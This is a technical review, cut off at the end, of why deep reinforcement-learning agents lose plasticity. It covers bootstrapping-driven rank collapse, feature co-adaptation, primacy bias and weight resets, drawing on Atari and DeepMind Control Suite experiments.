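# Why deep reinforcement-learning agents fail to learn good features: primacy bias, implicit under-parameterisation and loss of plasticity

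## How a deep reinforcement-learning agent learns features from moving targets

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates how good each action is and trains on the experience the agent gathers. Such agents often stop improving well short of good performance. Poor data may be the cause, since an agent that acts badly gathers less useful experience, but a network can also fail to learn from adequate data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) gave a freshly initialised network the stored experience of a failing agent. The new network learned the task quickly, although the old one, with the same design and the same data, had failed to.

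So training itself can leave a network less able to learn. *AltNet* (2025) describes a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a fresh network. Much of the research on this damage focuses on the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. A final linear layer computes the estimates from these features. The features form under unusual conditions, because the network's training targets keep moving and its own outputs help to set them.

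### Values and the Q-learning loss

At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a next state s′. In an Atari video game the state is roughly the last four screen images, the actions are the joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. A good policy produces a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so that later rewards count less. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew Q for the best policy could take the action with the highest value in each state.

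In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) used a maze on a 15 by 15 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 everywhere else, and a discount of 0.99. For an agent that takes the shortest route, a cell one step from the goal has a value of 1, a cell two steps away has a value of 0.99, and a cell fifty steps away has a value of about 0.61.

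The agent has to estimate such values from transitions, each of which records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In the Monte Carlo method, the agent waits until the episode ends and trains the network towards the return it observed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning can train the network before the episode ends, because its target is the reward just received plus the discounted value that the network currently assigns to the next state. Using the network's own estimate in the target is called bootstrapping.

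Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, joined this method to a deep network and named the result the deep Q-network, or DQN. In the form that later became standard, the loss for one transition is

loss = ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′. Everything before the minus sign is the target. Gradient descent changes only θ, the weights of the current network. The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of the target network, a delayed copy, which as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains takes over the current weights every so many steps and stays fixed in between. Other agents let the copy trail behind as a slow moving average. Without the delay, every update would shift the very target that it aims at.

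The transitions come from a replay buffer, which in DQN-style agents usually holds the latest million. Once the buffer is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest. For every update the agent draws a small batch at random, 32 transitions in the original DQN. Mnih and colleagues chose random sampling because successive game frames are very similar, and because they worried about feedback between the agent's estimates and its training data. If moving left looks best, the new data come mostly from the left of the screen, and if the estimates then change to favour moving right, the new data come mostly from the right. Sampling at random from a long history makes these shifts in the training data smaller.

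A buffer also lets the agent use the same transition many times. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines the replay ratio as the number of gradient updates per environment transition. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, so with batches of 32 an average transition is used in eight updates before it leaves the buffer. At a ratio of 4, it would be used in 128. Ratios that high are now common among the best agents, according to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), because more updates let an agent learn more from scarce data. Nikishin and colleagues warn that the network may then overfit the data it already has.

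Three other agents recur in the experiments. Rainbow is DQN with several improvements, including targets that add up a few real rewards before bootstrapping. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which handles continuous actions such as the force on a joint, trains a policy network alongside the value network. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) keeps no replay buffer and learns only from data its recent policy collected. But Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) study loss of plasticity in PPO too, in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*.

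### What good features have to do

The layers of a DQN before the last one compute a function φ that turns a state into a list of numbers, called features (256 of them in the 2013 network). The last layer holds one weight vector for each action and computes Q(s, a) as the weighted sum w_a · φ(s). If φ gives two states the same features, no choice of last-layer weights can give them different values, so the features have to separate states whose values differ. More generally, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Value-Improvement Path* that while the features stay fixed, training can only find the best approximation among the weighted sums of those features.

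Features can separate states without helping the agent generalise. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the extreme case where every state has its own feature. The agent can then fit any value function exactly, but experience in one state doesn't help with any other, so the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of states. At the opposite extreme, a single feature with the same output for every state needs few samples but can express only a constant. Between these extremes are features that let the agent apply what it learned in one state to unseen states with similar futures. *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018) lists this among the properties of a good representation.

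Features must also be useful for predicting values that the agent has not encountered yet. Dabney and colleagues argue that an agent must learn a sequence of value functions, one for each improvement of its policy, and that features can overfit the current one just as a classifier can overfit its training set. Suppose two maze cells are on opposite sides of the goal, each ten steps away. Both have the value 0.91, so a network can give them the same features and still predict their values accurately. If the goal moves next to one of them, their values will differ, but the network cannot predict different values from identical features. Within a single task the goal stays in place, but a better policy can have the same effect if it reaches a new reward from only one of two states that previously had equal values.

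Wang and colleagues ran the maze version of this test. They trained agents to reach one goal, froze the features, trained a new value network on them for each of 173 goals, and compared the result with learning from scratch. They did this for 150 sets of features. Many networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), the usual kind of unit, which outputs zero for any negative input, did very well when the new goal resembled the old one. For less similar goals, they did significantly worse than networks with no pre-training. One of the study's measures, diversity, is high when features distinguish between states that have similar values. Among the ReLU networks, transfer was clearly worse when diversity was low. However, the best features did not have extreme scores on any measure.

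Freezing the features makes the test harsh because an ordinary agent keeps training all its layers, so it can repair features that no longer suit the task if gradient descent can still change them. "Easy to change" therefore means that the last layer should be able to express new values using the current features, and that the layers below should still respond to training when those features are not enough.

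### Where the change comes from

In supervised learning the labels exist before training begins and stay as they are. A Q-learning agent has neither fixed inputs nor fixed labels.

The targets move partly because the policy changes. A state is worth more to an agent that acts well from there, so the true values change as the policy improves. The agent also reaches new states, which changes the inputs.

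Bootstrapping moves the targets even when the maze and the data stay the same. Suppose the buffer already holds every possible transition in the maze. For the cell two steps from the goal, the target is 0.99 times the estimate for the neighbouring cell. That estimate may start near 0, which puts the target near 0 too. Once the estimate has risen to 1, the target becomes 0.99. The target for the cell three steps away depends in turn on the estimate for this one. Without generalisation between cells, correct values spread outward by one step each time the target network copies the current weights, so the cell fifty steps away trains towards wrong targets until the forty-ninth copy.

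Different training set-ups switch these causes on and off:

| Training set-up | Do the inputs change? | Do the targets change? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | No | No |
| Fixed data and policy, observed returns | No | No |
| Fixed data and policy, bootstrapped targets | No | Yes, through bootstrapping |
| Improving policy, observed returns | Yes | Yes, through the policy |
| Improving policy, bootstrapped targets | Yes | Yes, through both |

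In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues held the policy fixed and compared training on bootstrapped targets with training on observed returns to isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

Moving targets can do lasting harm mainly because the network does not start afresh each time they change. As *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) points out, each round of optimisation starts from the weights at which the previous round ended. Late in training, the agent's network therefore starts from weights shaped by thousands of outdated targets, rather than from random weights on a scale that engineers chose because it trains well.

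### Failing to learn is different from forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the better-known problem with networks that train on changing data: after learning a new task, the network can no longer do an old one. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the network's ability to learn the next task. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Miklautz and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with the example of a network whose weights are frozen, which forgets nothing but cannot learn. To detect forgetting, an experimenter tests the network on the old task again. To detect lost plasticity, the experimenter trains it on new targets and compares the result with that of a fresh network. Remedies for the two problems can conflict, because protecting old weights guards against forgetting, while a reset, meant to restore plasticity, re-initialises some or all of the weights and deliberately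 discards what they held.

Klein and colleagues found no single accepted definition of plasticity loss in the literature. Most definitions concern trainability, the ability to reduce error on the training targets. Some researchers also include cases where, because of its earlier training, a network fits the training data as well as a newly initialised one but performs worse on unseen data.

### Two ways to count useful directions

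Researchers often track features by measuring their rank. They take n states, usually from the replay buffer, and write the features of each state as one row of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, measure how strongly the rows extend along each of d perpendicular directions. If 512 features are all proportional to one another, only one singular value is nonzero, and the last layer can do no more with them than with a single feature.

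Kumar and colleagues use the effective rank, the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

so it counts the leading directions that together make up 99% of the total. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, use the feature rank. They divide the matrix by √n, which keeps the singular values from growing with the size of the sample, and count how many exceed a fixed threshold, 0.01 in their experiments.

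Suppose the scaled singular values are 10, 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.05, which sum to 16.15. The two largest make up 92.9% of the sum and the three largest 99.1%, so the effective rank is 3. All five exceed the threshold of 0.01, so the feature rank is 5. Dividing every feature by 1,000 reduces the singular values to 0.01, 0.005, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00005. Their proportions don't change, so the effective rank stays at 3, but the feature rank drops to 0 because no value exceeds 0.01.

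The measures can part ways in the other direction too. Multiply only the largest of the original values by 100, and it alone makes up 99.4% of the new sum: the effective rank falls to 1 while the feature rank remains 5. (The effective rank adds up the singular values themselves. Klein and colleagues gloss it as a share of variance, but variance would call for their squares, and with squares the original example gives 2.)

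Which measure is more useful depends on the kind of damage. Lyle and colleagues chose an absolute threshold to detect features that shrink towards zero, which they observed in some agents that rarely received any reward. The effective rank misses this shrinkage but detects when a few directions become much larger than the rest. Shrinkage slows learning, even though larger last-layer weights could in principle restore the old values. If the features become a thousand times smaller, those weights must grow a thousand times larger, and under plain gradient descent each step is also a thousand times shorter for the same error, because the last layer's gradient is proportional to the features.

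Both numbers also depend on which states are sampled. If an agent reaches more varied states, the rank should rise even if its network stays the same, so a rank that falls while the agent explores more of a game is a stronger sign of trouble than the number alone suggests. According to Lyle and colleagues, a high rank appears necessary for progress on hard games but is clearly not sufficient. Other researchers instead count dormant units, whose average activation is near zero relative to the rest of their layer.

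### The benchmarks and their scores

Most of the evidence comes from two families of tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned hundreds of Atari 2600 games into test problems for learning agents, and the usual full-length run lasts 200 million frames per game. Atari 100k is a much shorter test of 100,000 agent steps, about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. It comes from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), which kept only games where its own method or Rainbow beat random play within that budget, so the hardest games are missing. With so little data, researchers are tempted to use high replay ratios, where the failure to learn often becomes more severe.

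The DeepMind Control Suite (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) is a set of tasks in which an agent moves simulated bodies with continuous actions. Nearly every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step over 1,000 steps, so scores range from 0 to 1,000. *V-Simba* (2026) still treats the suite as a standard benchmark, with tasks ranging from 3 state variables and 1 action variable to 223 state variables and 38 action variables.

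Atari games have no common scale, so researchers convert each score, setting random play to 0 and an average human to 1. Summaries across games can still mislead. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed that one game with an enormous score can dominate the mean, while the median does not change even if nearly half of the games score zero. On Atari 100k, a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs per game, and most studies have 3 to 10. They recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Ten runs on 26 games give 260 scores, and the middle 130 are averaged. However, this method can hide a large gain on a few games if those scores fall in the discarded top quarter.

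### Five explanations

Klein and colleagues list nine possible causes of plasticity loss. In October 2026, Grieco and colleagues wrote that many measures correlate with it but that the causal mechanisms are still unclear. *AltNet* treats the various explanations as aspects of one phenomenon, but they differ on where the damage begins, and five stand out.

Kumar and colleagues attribute poor features to bootstrapping, in which the network is trained by gradient descent on targets from earlier copies of itself. They argue that this confines the features to fewer and fewer directions, an effect they call implicit under-parameterisation. Nikishin and colleagues blame primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. Lyle and colleagues argue that training on a long series of changing targets reduces the network's ability to fit new ones, which they call capacity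 loss and most later papers call loss of plasticity. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) focuses on value divergence, in which value estimates grow far beyond any return the agent could obtain. The remaining explanation, for which Dabney and colleagues supply much of the theory, is that reward alone is too weak a signal to shape features suited to future value functions, so the agent needs auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that train the same features.

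## The view that bootstrapping reduces the rank of the features

A deep Q-network with 512 features can end up using only a few dozen of the directions those features could span. Kumar and colleagues argue that this happens because gradient descent tends to find solutions in which a few directions dominate, and bootstrapping uses each solution to produce the targets for the next, which repeats and strengthens the effect. They call this implicit under-parameterisation because a large network comes to behave like a small one even though no term in the loss encourages it.

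### The rank falls as training goes on

The cleanest evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed dataset, so changes in the data cannot explain changes in the features. Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on 2.5 million transitions per Atari game, a 5% sample of an earlier DQN agent's experience, and measured the effective rank of the features on batches of 2,048 transitions. After an initial period of learning, the rank fell, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Scores generally fell with it, and the rank tended to start falling near the point where the agent played best.

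The rank still collapsed when the dataset was four times as large and covered each game more broadly. It also collapsed under conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that holds down the value estimates of actions the data do not support. So neither a shortage of data nor a mismatch between the learned policy and the data seems to be the main cause.

In online training, where the agent does gather new experience, a higher replay ratio made the rank of DQN's features collapse earlier and lowered its scores. Some of this is expected, since a higher ratio means more updates for the same amount of play. But even after the same number of updates, higher ratios gave lower ranks in four of the five games. Rainbow showed the same pattern, so its multi-step targets did not prevent the problem.

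The results for SAC on simulated bodies are less consistent. On three of the four online tasks, more updates per step raised the effective rank and the agents did well. Rank and performance both dropped only on Ant, a more complex four-legged body. These results fit the idea that rank and performance move together, which *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) disputes, but they also show that extra bootstrapped updates don't always lower the rank.

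A low rank may hurt because the features can no longer fit the optimal values. In a gridworld of 16 by 16 cells, the researchers computed the optimal values exactly and measured how well a linear layer could fit them using the network's features. The error rose as the rank collapsed, and by the end of training the features could not predict the optimal values at all. In a variant where each cell had its own separate input, which makes it harder for the network to confuse cells, the rank dropped only slightly and the error went down. Nobody can compute optimal values for Atari games, but the error on the bootstrapped targets there tended to rise as the rank fell.

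### The controls that single out bootstrapping

Several things change at once as an ordinary Q-learning agent trains, and Kumar and colleagues removed these changes one at a time. They describe training as a series of fitting rounds, each with its own fixed targets.

| Experiment | Bootstrapped targets? | Changing policy? | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, Atari and gridworld | Yes | Yes | Falls |
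| New random weights at every round, gridworld | Yes | Yes | Falls |
| Values of one fixed policy, Atari | Yes | No | Falls |
| Monte Carlo returns, Atari | No | No | Rises, then levels off |
| Exact values of the current policy, gridworld | No | Yes | No significant fall |

In the experiment with new random weights, the re-initialised network has nothing in common with its predecessors except the targets they supply. If its rank still collapses, the damage can pass from one network to the next through the targets alone.

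In the last row, the targets kept moving because the policy kept improving, but they came from an exact calculation rather than from the network, and the rank did not collapse. Moving targets were therefore not enough to cause the collapse in this gridworld, which also required the network to generate the targets itself. These results do not rule out other causes of rank collapse, which can also occur in policy-gradient agents such as PPO.

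### The kernel argument

To explain the pattern, Kumar and colleagues offer two proofs, each about a simplified network. Both assume a fixed dataset and a fixed policy.

The first proof replaces the network with kernel regression, a standard mathematical stand-in for a very wide network under gradient descent. In each round the model minimises its squared error plus a penalty of strength c on complicated functions. The penalty imitates the effect of stopping after a limited number of gradient steps. On the training data, the solution for targets y_k is

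Q_(k+1) = A y_k, where A = G(cI + G)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and G contains the kernel similarity between each pair of data points. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue g, the model reproduces a fraction g/(g + c) of the target. With c = 1, it reproduces 90% of the target along an eigenvector with g = 9 but only half along one with g = 1. Each fit therefore loses more of the target's fine detail, which lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, than of its broad outline.

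In TD learning the targets are y_k = R + γPQ_k, where R lists the rewards and P holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to another under the policy. Substituting gives

Q_(k+1) = A(R + γPQ_k)

Now write S for γPA and start from Q_0 = 0. The first rounds are

Q_1 = AR

Q_2 = A(R + γPAR) = A(I + S)R

Q_3 = A(R + γPA(I + S)R) = A(I + S + S²)R

and in general Q_k = A M_k R, with M_k = I + S + … + S^(k−1). Since M_k helps turn rewards into values, directions in which it is relatively weak contribute relatively little to the value function.

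Suppose S is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue λ of S then becomes a singular value of M_k equal to

1 + λ + … + λ^(k−1) = (1 − λ^k) / (1 − λ)

For two directions with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, this gives:

| Round k | Singular value for 0.9 | Singular value for 0.5 | Smaller divided by larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
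| 10 | 6.51 | 2.00 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

The smaller value is almost at its limit after a few rounds, while the larger one keeps growing. The theorem generalises this: under the same conditions the ratio falls in every round for every pair of unequal eigenvalues, so the effective rank of M_k can never rise. If S has negative or complex eigenvalues but its eigenvectors are still perpendicular, the decline holds along an infinite sequence of rounds, and the rank may rise in between. (The printed theorem also caps the ratio at that of the eigenvalues themselves, 0.56 here. The example breaks this cap in its first three rounds, but the downward trend doesn't depend on it.)

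The ratio approaches 0.2 rather than zero, which weakens the argument considerably. In self-distillation, where a model trains only on its own previous outputs, each round would multiply the two directions by 0.9 and 0.5, so the ratio would fall to about 0.003 after ten rounds. TD learning adds the true rewards back at every round, which keeps the weaker direction from vanishing. In the example, the effective rank stays at 2 because the larger value never reaches 99% of the total.

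Adding more directions changes little. If the eigenvalues of S lie between 0 and 0.99, every singular value of M_k lies between 1 and 100. With 512 such values, the effective rank cannot drop below 255. The real Atari networks kept 20 to 100 directions, far below that minimum, though the comparison is loose because M_k is not the feature matrix.

The ratios in M_k fall even when c = 0, where the matrix A is the identity and the model fits every target perfectly, as a table of values would. They fall because M_k is then converging to (I − γP)⁻¹, the matrix that converts rewards into exactly correct values. Part of the decline in the proof therefore comes from learning the values correctly. The kernel argument gives a reason for some loss of rank under repeated bootstrapping, but it doesn't show that the loss is severe or harmful.

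### The deep linear argument

The second proof deals more directly with the features. It uses a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear units, so its features are a product of weight matrices applied to the input. The proof tracks how the singular values of this product change during gradient descent.

If the network has N layers, a singular value σ changes at a speed proportional to

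σ^(2 − 2/(N−1)) × (the strength of the loss gradient in that direction)

With four layers the exponent is 4/3. If two singular values start at 1 and 0.1 and the loss pushes both upwards equally hard, the smaller reaches only 0.22 by the time the larger reaches 8, so the ratio between them grows from 10 to about 36. With three layers the exponent is 1, and the ratio grows only if the loss pushes harder on the larger value. Kumar and colleagues tracked the singular values of a real network on the Atari game Seaquest and found the largest ones orders of magnitude above the rest.

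This also applies to supervised learning, where a mild bias towards few directions usually helps a network generalise. Bootstrapping differs because it repeats the process. In a task with no rewards and no discounting, where every state leads back to itself, the targets are simply the network's previous outputs. Keeping the old weights would fit these targets perfectly at the old rank, but gradient descent tends to find a solution with a slightly larger error and a lower rank. That solution then provides the next targets, and the rank drops again.

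Rewards and movement between states can add detail to the targets and so push the rank up. The proof allows for an increase of at most c_k in round k and arrives at the bound

rank after k rounds ≤ initial rank + (sum of the increases c_j) − (sum of the fitting errors, each divided by λ_j)

where λ_j measures how strongly gradient descent favours low rank in round j. In general the c_j could outweigh the reductions. Near the correct values, however, the targets barely differ from the network's current outputs, c_k is zero, and the rank falls in that round as long as some fitting error remains. On this account the features are at risk just as the value estimates become accurate.

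The assumptions are strong:

- Gradient descent takes infinitely small steps.
- All layers except the last start out "balanced", meaning that neighbouring layers share the same singular values.
- The network can represent every bootstrapped target exactly.
- At the end of each round, the weights minimise the fitting error plus a penalty on effective rank.

The proof depends most on the last assumption. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the true form of the preference is unknown and that they substitute the rank penalty for it to make the analysis tractable. The proof therefore assumes that gradient descent prefers low rank and shows how that preference would build up over rounds. It also covers only a single round near the correct values, since an update could move the network away from them again.

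### Penalising uneven singular values

If low rank causes poor performance, raising the rank should help. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, equal to the square of the largest singular value of the features minus the square of the smallest, with a weight of 0.001. This penalty pushes the singular values towards equality and has a useful gradient, unlike effective rank, which jumps between whole numbers.

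| Agent | Setting | Games improved | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Offline, 5% of the data | 16 of 16 | +74.5% |
| CQL | Offline, 5% of the data | 11 of 16 | +14.1% |
| Rainbow | Online, replay ratio of 4 | 12 of 16 | +20.6% |
| DQN | Online, high replay ratio | Not given | −11.5% |

The penalty helped the weakest baseline most, ordinary DQN, which does badly on small offline datasets. CQL, which was designed for such data, gained much less, and online DQN got worse. The penalty usually raised the effective rank, but in Pong the rank did not rise and the agent still played poorly.

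Even the gains are hard to attribute to rank, because shrinking the features also lowers the penalty. Halving every feature cuts the penalty to a quarter but leaves the effective rank unchanged. The smaller features may themselves have helped. Kumar and colleagues themselves conclude that the penalty treats a symptom, not the root cause.

### When successive states get similar features

A year later, much of the same team proposed a more specific cause. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied the two state-action pairs used in a bootstrapped update. The network adjusts the value of the current pair towards a target that includes the value of the next pair. They measured the dot product of the two pairs' feature vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. During offline training, the dot product kept growing even after the average value estimate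 had settled, a pattern they call feature co-adaptation.

Their key experiment compared four kinds of target on two Atari games:

- **Monte Carlo regression** did not bootstrap.
- **Offline SARSA** bootstrapped from the action that the dataset records for the next state.
- **TD learning** bootstrapped from an average over the actions that the data-collecting policy might have taken there, whether or not the dataset contains them.
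- **Q-learning** bootstrapped from the action with the highest estimated value.

The dot products stayed low and flat for Monte Carlo regression and offline SARSA but climbed for TD learning and Q-learning. Offline SARSA and TD learning both bootstrap and estimate the values of the same policy, so bootstrapping alone could not have caused the climb. The difference was that TD learning's targets used next actions that the network had never trained on.

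This makes the 2020 controls harder to interpret, because replacing bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns also removes every target that depends on an unseen action. Offline SARSA separates the two factors by bootstrapping only from actions in the dataset, and the result suggests that the problem comes from combining bootstrapping with unseen actions. However, the experiment measured feature dot products, not effective rank, so it doesn't directly show what makes the rank fall.

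The proposed mechanism starts from the fact that a very large network can fit its training targets with many different settings of its weights. Random noise in the gradient makes the weights wander among these settings until they reach one that is stable. Building on earlier theory of supervised learning, Kumar and colleagues show that, under a simple model of the noise, the stable settings are those that make the following quantity stationary, in effect a minimum:

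sum over the data of ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′)

∇Q is the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the weights. For the last layer's weights, this gradient is the feature vector. The first term also appears in supervised learning and keeps the features small. The second appears only in TD learning. It has a minus sign, so the quantity shrinks as the features of successive pairs become larger and more alike.

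A toy case shows why unseen actions matter. Each feature vector is a single number, 1 for the current pair and x for the next. If the next pair never appears in the data as a current pair, the quantity is 1 − γx, which falls without limit as x grows. If the next pair does appear, and leads back to the first, the quantity becomes 1 + x² − 2γx, which is smallest at x = γ. Training on the next pair adds the x² term, which stops x from growing without limit. In a real network, the features can grow like this without changing the values if they grow in directions to which the last layer gives no weight.

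Co-adapted features can destabilise learning. With the features frozen, TD learning fails to converge once the summed dot products between the features of successive state-action pairs reach 1/γ times the summed squared lengths of the current features. The researchers also started DQN and CQL from a network that already played well and had small dot products. Performance dropped at once and the dot products rose, while the training loss stayed low. On Asterix, CQL's score fell from 5,000 to about 2,000.

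The remedy, also called DR3, adds the dot products to the loss as a penalty. From the same starting point on Asterix, CQL with DR3 fell only to about 4,300. Across 17 Atari games with 5% of the data, DR3 raised CQL's normalised score, averaged over training, from 78.1 to 105.7. It raised the same score from 25.9 to 60.2 for random ensemble mixture (REM), an offline method that trains many value estimates on shared features. The median gain over plain CQL was 31.5%, compared with the 14.1% that the 2020 paper reported for the singular-value penalty.

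DR3 contains no term that rewards high rank, yet it prevented rank collapse in DQN and CQL. This suggests that the collapse is at least partly a by-product of co-adaptation. In REM, whose features had a high effective rank to begin with, DR3 lowered the rank while improving play. Kumar and colleagues therefore interpret the 2020 findings as linking extremely low rank to poor performance, without implying that every increase in rank is an improvement. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that lowering a rank-like measure improved one agent on the HalfCheetah running task, though the benefit did not carry over cleanly to other tasks.

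The size of the features seems to matter as well as their direction. On Atari, the angle between successive feature vectors was generally close to zero, so it could not be used to predict a decline. On the Hopper task, the angle grew during training but so did the dot product, so the vectors must have become longer. Effective rank would not reflect such growth. Updating the target network less often did not reliably keep the dot products small. In a gridworld, longer delays between copies first reduced them and then sharply increased them. All of these results come from fixed datasets, and the theory does not cover an agent whose data change as it learns.

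### TD learning can also build good features

Recent theoretical results differ on whether rank loss is inherent to TD learning. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* attributes it to the weights from which each round of training starts. The paper analyses the rank of the neural tangent kernel matrix, whose entries measure how much a gradient step on one example changes the prediction for another. If this matrix lacks full rank, small gradient steps cannot correct some patterns of error. The matrix has full rank with probability 1 for a sufficiently large network with random weights, but this is not guaranteed for a network that starts from the previous round's weights.

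Losing the guarantee doesn't mean that rank must collapse. The argument also attributes the problem to the weights, but in the 2020 gridworld experiment, feature rank fell even when every round began with new random weights. The two accounts concern the ranks of different matrices, so both could be right about different kinds of damage.

Other results suggest the opposite. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (Tang and Munos, 2023) proves that if the environment is reversible, the error of the value estimates strictly decreases over time when the features and last layer train together. Reversible roughly means that in the long run, the agent moves between any two states equally often in each direction. Many tasks violate this condition. For example, a game character that falls off a ledge can't move directly back up.

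Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, follow the actual gradient steps of a small ReLU network. They construct a family of tasks in which values depend on hidden quadratic patterns in the observations, and prove that the first informative TD update moves the features towards those patterns. Updating all the weights improves predictions more than updating the last layer alone, and the response to the quadratic pattern is 2(d + 1) times as large, where d is the number of observation variables (22 times as large for ten variables).

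The estimates that supply the targets don't have to be accurate for this to work. In these tasks, an agent can use a partly trained estimate for a later stage of an episode to learn useful features for an earlier stage that has no reward of its own.

The analysis by Li and colleagues assumes conditions very different from those in which Kumar and colleagues saw ranks collapse. Each stage of the episode has its own network, the agent explores at random, and every update uses newly collected data. The number of updates is modest, growing roughly in proportion to the episode length times d. The Atari networks, by contrast, shared one set of features across the whole game and received millions of updates on the same stored transitions. Their rank fell only after an initial period in which they learned to play.

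## The view that agents overfit their earliest experience

A network that trains repeatedly on stored transitions may overfit the oldest ones. Nikishin and colleagues call this the primacy bias, after the human tendency to form a view from the first facts learned and pay less attention to later ones.

Overfitting to early experience can make itself worse, because the agent's own behaviour determines what data it collects. A network that has overfitted a few poor first attempts produces a poor policy. That policy collects poor data, which make it harder to escape the overfitted solution.

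### Priming an agent, and rescuing its data

Nikishin and colleagues tested the idea with SAC on quadruped-run, a Control Suite task in which a simulated four-legged body has to run. In their "heavy priming" experiment, the agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, then returned to ordinary training at one update per step. An agent trained normally would have collected 100,000 transitions over that many updates. After almost a million further transitions, the primed agent had still not recovered. An L2 penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero, did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

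Heavy priming shows that early damage can last, but since nobody trains agents this way, it doesn't show that ordinary training causes the damage. The nature of the damage is also disputed. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* re-ran the experiment and attributes the failure to diverging value estimates.

Their experiment with a failing agent's data used a more realistic failure, in which SAC trained on the same task with nine updates per step. A new agent with identical settings started with the failing agent's replay buffer, and its returns soon approached the best possible.

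This result implies that the first agent failed because of what training had done to its networks. It had collected enough useful data, its network was large enough, and nine updates per step were not too many in themselves, since the new agent used the same ratio.

The experiment does not show when the harm occurred. The new agent sampled from a large, varied buffer from its first update, while the old one made its first updates on very few transitions. That difference is consistent with the primacy bias, but the old agent's network could also have deteriorated later and for other reasons.

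### The first reset results

If an agent has collected good data but learned bad weights, an obvious remedy is to reset the weights and keep the data. Nikishin and colleagues did this at regular intervals with SAC and with two agents that learn from images, SPR (which builds on Rainbow) and DrQ (which handles continuous control).

| Agent | Benchmark | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
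|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari 100k | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Control Suite, from state variables | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Control Suite, from images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means. SPR improved on 18 of the 26 Atari games. Its plain mean rose much more, from 0.58 to 0.91, but over half of that rise came from one game, Up N Down, where the score rose from about 8,900 to 60,200.

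Each score in the table is the best over several replay ratios, and SAC's best ratio was different with and without resets. Holding everything else at its default gives a clearer picture:

| Replay ratio | SAC without resets | SAC with resets | With divided by without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 | 2.2 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 | 3.9 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 | 13 |

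Resets more than doubled the score at a replay ratio of 32 but seem to have lowered it at a ratio of 1, though the confidence intervals at that ratio overlap. The main benefit of resets was therefore to make high replay ratios usable, as one would expect if repeated training on scarce data causes the damage.

Noisier targets had a similar effect. Like Rainbow, SPR sums several real rewards in each target, and longer sums vary more between episodes. Resets improved SPR by up to 40% when the sum covered 20 steps but not at all when it covered three, which is the pattern that should appear if the network fits noise in its early data.

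One DrQ run shows the failure in a task with rare rewards, where a cart has to swing up a pole. The agent made no progress, although roughly 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal. Exploration had therefore found the reward, but the value network had failed to learn from it. With resets, DrQ learned a nearly optimal policy.

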